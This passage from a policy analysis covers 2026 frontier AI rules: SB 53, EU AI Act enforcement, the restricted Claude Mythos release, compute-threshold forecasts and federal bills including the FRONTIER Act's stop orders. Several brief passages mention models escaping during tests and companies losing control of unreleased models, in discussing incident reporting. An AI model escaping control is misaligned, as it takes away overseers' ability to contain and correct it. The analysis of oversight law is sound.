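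California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of POLITICO's reporting, he mentioned consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws when discussing the wider industry. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, made as part of its 2025 restructuring, that included security commitments. These tools apply regardless of training compute or release, but an official has to decide to use them after something has gone wrong, whereas a duty to report incidents is supposed to bring the event to the official's attention.

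Fortune (2026) reported that by late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. The article quoted an expert who warned that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it to selected organizations to let them repair their systems first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organizations received access.

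Employees had been using an early version since February 24. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. The public learned this about six weeks later from the model's system card, where Anthropic also described problems in its safety processes that it had found only after staff started using the model.

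#### California

The partners' access almost certainly counted as deployment under SB 53. They mainly used Mythos to search their own software for flaws rather than to evaluate the model, and that is ordinary use however few partners there were. A transparency report was therefore due by the time they got access.

Anthropic said it considered the system card important to publish "despite the lack of general access", and that its decision to hold the model back didn't come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the card contains much of what SB 53 requires, such as the type of output, the restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. For regulatory purposes, a footnote uses the compliance framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The voluntary policy reserves the term for worse outcomes, such as threats to human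 existence.

The law did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos. Anthropic could lawfully have sold it to everyone, as long as it followed its own framework and published its report. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks, and that a maximum fine of $1 million per violation is "hardly a major disincentive".

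For the weeks of internal use before April, California relies on risk summaries that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made this information public. Wiener told legislators in 2025 that companies would instead send it to the office confidentially, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. So nobody outside the companies and the state can tell what Anthropic reported about Mythos, or whether OpenAI warned of anything like the Hugging Face break-in.

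*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that companies have little guidance on what specific information to include in these summaries. An official who received one page from one developer and fifty from another would have no common standard for judging either. The paper proposed four headings: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards it has and who is in charge of them.

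#### Europe

In Brussels, people disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft it, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. Farrell (2026) argued in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the Act applies from pre-training onwards to any model a company plans to sell in the EU, and that this gave the AI Office some room to act. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development.

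The Commission relied instead on the Code of Practice. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters in April that Anthropic had committed to the Code, which he said requires a company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Relying on the Code avoids the argument about what counts as placing a model on the market, but it works only for companies that have signed. Meta hasn't. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter is the relevant one here.

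By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Commission hadn't used its power to designate a model as having systemic risk. Designation would probably have achieved little, since CMS saw no realistic doubt that Mythos belonged in that class anyway. But it was uncertain whether Anthropic owed any duties for the model before selling it.

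Meanwhile, the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its results within a week of the announcement, although Britain has no law of this kind and the institute depends on companies' cooperation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic was going to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join the partner program. ENISA's access, like the British institute's, came by invitation. The Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation only since August, and a developer in Anthropic's position could still contest whether that power covers a model it hasn't placed on the market.

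Anthropic later offered a more capable model as two products. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and was available only to trusted partners. This arrangement raises fewer doubts under EU law because the Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as the same model. If Fable 5 is on sale in Europe, Mythos 5 also counts as on the market.

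The strongest government intervention in any release that year came from outside the four laws. In June the Trump administration in effect limited how widely Anthropic could offer its Mythos-class models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

### The model behind the mathematics papers

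OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 came from an unreleased model. Some outside users had access to Mythos, but in this case the public received only the model's work. Publishing a proof doesn't make the model available to anyone, so the papers weren't a deployment under California's definition, and OpenAI didn't owe a transparency report for them.

If the model's training passed 10^26 operations, OpenAI's framework had to cover it, and any assessment of the risks from using it internally belonged in the confidential summaries. How EU law applies to this kind of internal use is disputed. Proving theorems isn't obviously essential to a service that OpenAI sells, and it isn't clear whose rights it affects. Mathematicians could therefore check the proofs but had no legal right to even basic facts about the system that produced them.

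### Enforcement to date

The Commission played down the August 2 start of its enforcement powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said that in one important way nothing would change. It would use its formal powers where those discussions weren't enough. The AI Office made early use of these powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information. Starting with discussions suits duties that run throughout a model's life, because officials can raise a problem before a release as well as after. It also leaves outsiders very little to judge, since the discussions are private.

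The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and only four months had passed by early December.

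California's attorney general was building an AI accountability program in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerned sexualized images generated by the company's chatbot, a matter SB 53 doesn't cover. The state appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53. A year without one could equally mean that developers complied or that the attorney general's office has trouble finding violations, because most of the continuous duties produce no public document.

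By January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will begin publishing anonymized reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). If the office keeps to the threshold it described in August, its first summary won't include the Hugging Face break-in.

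## How many models and companies each trigger catches

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models and companies the four laws cover. The estimates are rough, but they show why a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. They also suggest that only a handful of companies are subject to the full duties in the American states.

### The forecast for 2028

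Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total compute available for AI. They had two estimates of its growth, 3.4 times a year and 6.3 times, and gave the lower one three times as much weight. The result is about 4.1 times a year.
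2. Set aside part of it for training models that developers release: 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. The rest goes to serving users, research experiments and other work.
3. Assume that the largest training run of the year usually takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen since 2017, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

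The table gives the median result from 1,000 runs of the calculation, each using different values for the uncertain quantities. The brackets show the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

| Released models to date | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
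| Above 10^27 operations | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the real counts all fell within its ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The end of 2024 is a slightly better test, because they had left it out of the fitting. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to its estimated value.

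The medians are probably somewhat low. The database includes only models that meet some test of importance, such as a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million, and its coverage is less complete for models further behind the frontier. The forecast also counts only released models, but a company can have duties under the state laws for a model it never releases.

### Why the count accelerates

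The acceleration follows from the fourth step. A group of models ten times smaller than another gets about a tenth of the compute, but each model in it also needs about a tenth as much. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contains about the same number of new models, roughly 15 a year in the forecast. If C is the compute of the year's largest run and T is the threshold, then:

New models above the threshold ≈ 15 × log10(C / T)

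When C grows about fourfold a year and T stays fixed, the logarithm rises by about 0.6 a year, so each year has about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. The forecast medians for the 10^25 threshold fit this well, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The number grows because the frontier moves further above the threshold while developers keep releasing models between the two.

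Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical pattern in which algorithmic efficiency often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, with half as many operations by January 2027 and a quarter as many by May 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models each year while also missing more of the capable ones.

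### What Epoch has counted

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That count is almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for 2027 is similar, at 24, but it isn't independent confirmation because both projections extrapolate from Epoch's data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre doesn't appear to have published a count of models. Its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers ways to estimate and verify training compute.

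Even a perfect count of this kind wouldn't match the number of models in the EU's systemic-risk class. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o but thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 and GPT-4o came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. Some models on the list may also never have reached the EU market.

The individual estimates are uncertain too. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

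### The companies above $500 million

Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Whether a company owes the full duties in California in late 2026 depends on its largest training run and its 2025 revenue.

Revenue is usually easier to check than compute. Most big technology companies publish accounts that put them far above the revenue threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic both took in billions of dollars in 2025. The best public figures for compute are Epoch's, which are more than a year old.

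| Company | Highest figure from Epoch, mid-2025 | Revenue above $500 million? | Large frontier developer in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes, with its affiliate SpaceX | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Almost certainly |
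| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (unfinished) | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No model on the list | Yes | Uncertain |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Unclear | Uncertain |
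| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably not | Probably not |

The answer is therefore between four companies and about a dozen. Only Grok-3 is clearly above 10^26 on these figures, since Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. But Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI didn't deny that the law covered it. Google has released several generations of larger models since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Epoch had no compute figures for the latest ones.

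For the companies marked uncertain, the doubt is nearly always about compute. A journalist can look up Nvidia's revenue but not how many operations its largest training run used. New York's public list of companies that have filed disclosure statements, due from 2027, should settle some of these cases.

### Who is missed

The revenue condition in the developer test exempts a well-funded laboratory with few sales from most of the state duties. Such companies have reached the frontier before. In 2023 the startup Inflection, which was barely selling anything, announced a model trained with 10^25 operations. At the time, the database Kumar and Manning used had only four models above that size. A startup that trained a frontier model today with so few sales would have only the basic duties in California, while the EU would cover its model in full.

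Foreign developers of open-weight models can escape these laws for several reasons. The model test excludes models trained with relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Newer Chinese models may have used much more, but outsiders often can't tell. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, notes that Alibaba didn't disclose the compute behind Qwen. The revenue condition wouldn't exempt Alibaba, but it could exempt a smaller Chinese laboratory. Under any trigger, a state attorney general would still have to collect penalties from a foreign company that might have no office or assets in the United States.

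The model test leaves out small distilled models. Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, warns that a company could train a large "teacher" model and distill its abilities into a small one that SB 53 doesn't cover. The warning is only partly right, because a company that trains a teacher above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer. If it is large, its framework must cover the teacher even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. But if the company kept the teacher private and sold only the small model, it would probably never owe a transparency report for either.

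Curl suggests that California may need to count the compute used to train the teacher model toward the distilled model's total. This would close the gap, but a university that trained a tiny model on text from a frontier model might then count as a frontier developer. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed avoided this by covering a distilled model only if it cost more than $5 million to train. A similar minimum would make Curl's proposal more practical.

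Companies that adapt someone else's model are harder to classify. According to Curl, SB 53 seems to count the compute that went into the original model. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might become a large frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model, although advancing AI isn't its business. Curl also worries that if the law doesn't count that compute, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, could offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

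The second outcome is more likely. The statutory definition, as reproduced on the California Department of Technology's page about the law, counts only compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. So the gap comes from the developer test, but this time from its compute condition rather than its revenue condition. In the EU, most of these companies fall well below the one-third limit for modifiers, so the model test excludes them.

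Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb and include Google and Microsoft. It is less clear whether it would cover a company like Harvey, whose whole business is AI but which mainly adapts other companies' models.

### Who may be caught without need

The main problem with the EU's model test is that its compute threshold is fixed, so it catches models well behind the frontier. Epoch's list includes the original GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and Inflection-2, at 10^25. Both date from 2023 and are now far behind the best models, but any later model trained with the same amount of compute is still presumed to have systemic risk.

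The list also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo. Kumar and Manning weren't sure whether the EU would consider such models general-purpose, but the Commission's guidelines, published three months later, suggest that they can qualify. A video generator could do a great deal of harm through faked footage, but it seems unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. Here too, the model test catches these models because it measures how much compute a developer used, not what the model learned to do. The state laws probably leave video generators out, because they cover only models designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

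Under the state laws, the companies most likely to be covered unnecessarily are medium-sized latecomers. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, three models will have passed 10^28 operations by the end of 2028. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trains its first model above 10^26 that year. The model would use about a hundredth of the compute of the leaders' models, and its abilities might be widely available by then, yet the company would need a framework and a yearly audit in Illinois. The revenue condition doesn't exclude this company, so the problem is again the fixed compute threshold.

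Large companies in other industries are a smaller problem than critics of developer-level triggers feared. Epoch's list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Aramco's oil revenue far exceeds $500 million, so a training run about nine times larger would make it a large frontier developer. But few oil companies will train models of that size, and one that did would be a serious AI developer whatever else it sold. A trigger based on revenue alone would cover thousands of companies with no connection to AI.

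California's law also still covers companies that have left the business, because its developer test uses the words "has trained". Such a company would have few obligations in practice if it had deleted all its models, but a large one would still need a published framework.

### Adjusting the EU test

The European Commission can correct both kinds of error without a new law, by designating efficient models that fall below the threshold or by raising the threshold. It has said it could also add thresholds.

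By Kumar and Manning's figures, raising the Commission's threshold tenfold would delay growth in the number of models it catches by about two years. If the Commission had raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2026, the median count would have fallen from 77 models to 24, but it would be back to 81 by the end of 2028.

A moving threshold would last longer. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. In the formula above, T then rises with C, so the number of new models covered each year stays about the same. Their median estimate is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, but the ranges are wide (7 to 35 for 2028). A regulator could fix the threshold at the start of each three-month period so that developers know whether a model is covered.

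As Kumar and Manning point out, the case for a moving threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its closeness to the frontier. A moving threshold suits only the second case. It also requires knowing the size of the largest model, which its developer may keep secret. The AI Office could get the figure from the notices providers must send, but a small developer would need the office to publish it.

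In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also saw a need for clearer guidance on when a company can be reasonably certain that a model will exceed it. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

### Adjusting the state tests

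Only the Legislature can change California's definitions. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as of August 2026. The department stopped accepting public comments for its first review at the start of June.

Under the statute, "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" developers who are "themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" well-resourced frontier developers. Given these purposes, some of the errors above seem worth correcting. A company that stopped training models years ago isn't at the frontier, and neither is a latecomer whose model is a hundred times smaller than the leaders'. A startup that has raised $4 billion is well-resourced whatever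 its revenue, so the third purpose would support a test based on spending or funding.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis of September 2025, the department can recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as new numerical thresholds. It must consider whether a company can apply a criterion before training starts and whether outsiders can verify the result. A company can't test a model's capabilities before training it, and outsiders can't easily verify training compute. Revenue does well on both factors, so the Legislature may be reluctant to drop it, even though it leaves well-funded startups with little revenue facing lighter requirements.

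The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. If only California changed its definitions, the three states would no longer share a trigger.

Researchers are still debating the law's scope. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

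Governor Newsom of California proposed a broader change on November 18. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, the new duties would apply regardless of compute or revenue. They would cover the rich startup, the distilled model and the company that adapts someone else's model, along with thousands of small businesses that pose no catastrophic risk. The announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful" models, so the state may intend a narrower group, but its recommendations include no new compute or revenue threshold.

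## June to December 2026: federal proposals and the choice of trigger

Members of Congress had been working on federal rules for more than five months when Newsom made his recommendations in November. Two detailed proposals came from the same pair of House members. Both keep California's compute test but change the test for company size. The second also adds a power, which none of the three states has, to order a company to stop developing or using a particular model.

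### Two House bills, seven weeks apart

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4. On July 23 they introduced a reworked version of its frontier AI rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
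|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Compute above 10^26 operations, and revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Compute above 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
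| Owed at release | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Continuous duties | Large: framework and twice-yearly checks by a licensed verifier | Large: framework, yearly audit, registration, and summaries about internal use every three months. Very large: ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier as well |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Yes, for any frontier developer |
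| Expiry | Transparency rules lapse after three years | None |

The June draft gave companies a year to publish a framework and ended the duty three years after enactment, so it required published frameworks for only two years. A House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft fell well short of what was needed, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal because it counts what a company spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. They used $1 billion in one year as a sample threshold, about three times the bill's annual average. The bill also applies its test on the first day of every month, while a company's status in California changes only in January. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's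 office that tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators.

But the revenue conditions still exclude some developers that spend heavily. A startup that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned nothing wouldn't be a large developer under the bill, but it would be if it had earned $20 million a year for three years. Similarly, a laboratory that spent $30 billion over three years and earned $4 billion wouldn't count as very large, so it wouldn't need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

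In one respect, the FRONTIER Act is stricter on small developers than the state laws are. The states' penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, but the Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day for any frontier developer that breaks its reporting rules. The risk of a fine would give the startup with no revenue a reason to publish its transparency report.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to *lower* a compute threshold. The bill could therefore release latecomers from its duties as the frontier moves on, but only Congress could extend it to efficient models. (The posted text prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations. The sponsors' summary confirms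 that they mean 10^26.)

#### Updates and incidents

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that calls for a new risk assessment. The invented company's October training changed the model but not necessarily how the company deployed it. On a literal reading, a much better version might need no new report. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, so a regulator would settle the question instead of each company.

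The same official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, something the state laws don't do.

The bill's definition of an incident is also broader than California's. Theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does "loss of control" of a model. If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, assuming one of the models involved was a frontier model. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that a model that escapes during a test is still under control once staff shut it down.

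### Audits examine companies, stop orders name models

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act requires outside verification at the developer level. A very large developer must hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary to assess its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The verifier reports at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer holds. The verifier also examines internal use, so it still has material to review in a year when the developer releases no model.

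Unlike Illinois's auditors, the verifier has a legal standard to apply. A company's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is demanding because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. The bill lets the verifier choose the method in its own plan, which the Under Secretary must approve. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations. The bill doesn't require the company to carry them out, although the licensing rules may specify when corrective action is mandatory.

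Section 8 uses a model-level trigger. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order must name both the developer and the model or models. A failed audit wouldn't be enough, because a company can be badly run without having a dangerous model, or have one despite excellent procedures.

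The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict only some uses of a model, some groups of users, or use without certain safeguards. For example, an order could forbid general sale of a model like Claude Mythos Preview but allow trusted partners to use it to repair their software. Congress could instead allow an order against a whole company, as regulators can close a failing bank, but stopping one model this way would also remove every harmless product the company sells.

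Another reason the stop power needs a model-level trigger is that a startup's model could be as dangerous as Google's. The power therefore applies to any developer that has passed 10^26 operations, however small its revenue. It does not cover a dangerous model below that threshold.

An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if the risk is too urgent.
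2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, supported by written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. To extend the final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The first two orders can therefore stop a model for up to 135 days. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 10 years.

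A developer could easily evade an order against one model by making a slightly different one, so the bill extends each order to related models. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers anything made by modifying the named model's weights, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. It also covers models that the developer trains after the order, in substantial part, on the named model's outputs. An October order against the invented company's large model would have covered the small distilled copy it made in November. If the company had made the copy from fresh weights in September, the Secretary would have had to name it separately.

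*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill assigns nearly all the work to the Under Secretary but provides hardly any means to do it. The June draft authorized higher pay for technical experts and $100 million a year for three years for an existing federal AI center, but the later bill does neither. These omissions matter most for stop orders, because officials would need to understand an unfamiliar model within days.

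#### Who else could stop a model

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Section 8 had been law in June, when the Trump administration limited Anthropic's Mythos-class models, the administration would have had to make written findings and face a court if it was acting on such a risk.

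Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the bill applied only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The damage threshold and the Commerce Department's role can't fully explain why the bill would be weaker, since the FRONTIER Act uses similar figures and also gives the department exclusive powers.

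### The Senate draft and the November outline

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters and notes that nobody had published a text.

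The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, so its trigger is model-level. Its duty of care would resemble SB 1047's and would influence a company's choices throughout development. The blocking power, as reported, covers only release, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from testing the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, can cover internal use.

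The negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests also affects the blocking power, because the tester supplies most of the evidence for stopping a model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which had published its own framework in August, wrote to the Senate on September 16 with more than a dozen other organizations. They asked for safety standards set by the government instead of companies, mandatory independent audits, and closer examination of models before internal or external deployment. They argued that these measures were needed because companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. A developer-level trigger could work for the audits,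 but a check before each deployment requires a model-level trigger.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it seems to have stayed there. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

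### What preemption would do to the state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), those laws included the three frontier AI laws and a California law on disclosing training data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and leave states unable to respond to new harms. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported.

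The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States could still enforce general laws, such as the consumer protection laws that attorneys general used against OpenAI.

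The preemption clause would make the choice of federal trigger more important, because it covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties cover only companies above the thresholds. If a company with a cheap and dangerous model fell below the thresholds, no state could require it to publish its safety plans or hire an auditor to check them.

The preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework. California couldn't enforce its own framework rules in the meantime.

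*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong essay, warns that the federal replacement might not survive in court and criticizes the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The second complaint is a little too strong, because the bill doesn't include retaliation among the subjects it closes to the states. The protections in California and Illinois would therefore probably survive, though New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent for staff there.

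Some critics of the June draft preferred the new version. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. A federal audit requirement would create demand for the work AVERI promotes, but self-interest less easily explains Purser's praise of the preemption clause.

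### The White House accord

While Congress was negotiating, the administration relied on voluntary measures. A June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which are tied to particular models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is mostly about the companies themselves. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.)

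On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord has no threshold. A company takes on the commitments by signing, which avoids disputes about counting operations or revenue. But a company can also stay outside by declining to sign, as a developer can with the EU's Code of Practice. The deadlines are calendar dates, so they apply whether or not a company is about to release anything. They are also early compared with Illinois, which doesn't require an audit until 2028. But the auditors will start before the minimum standards exist, so they will initially have to decide for themselves what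 to look for.

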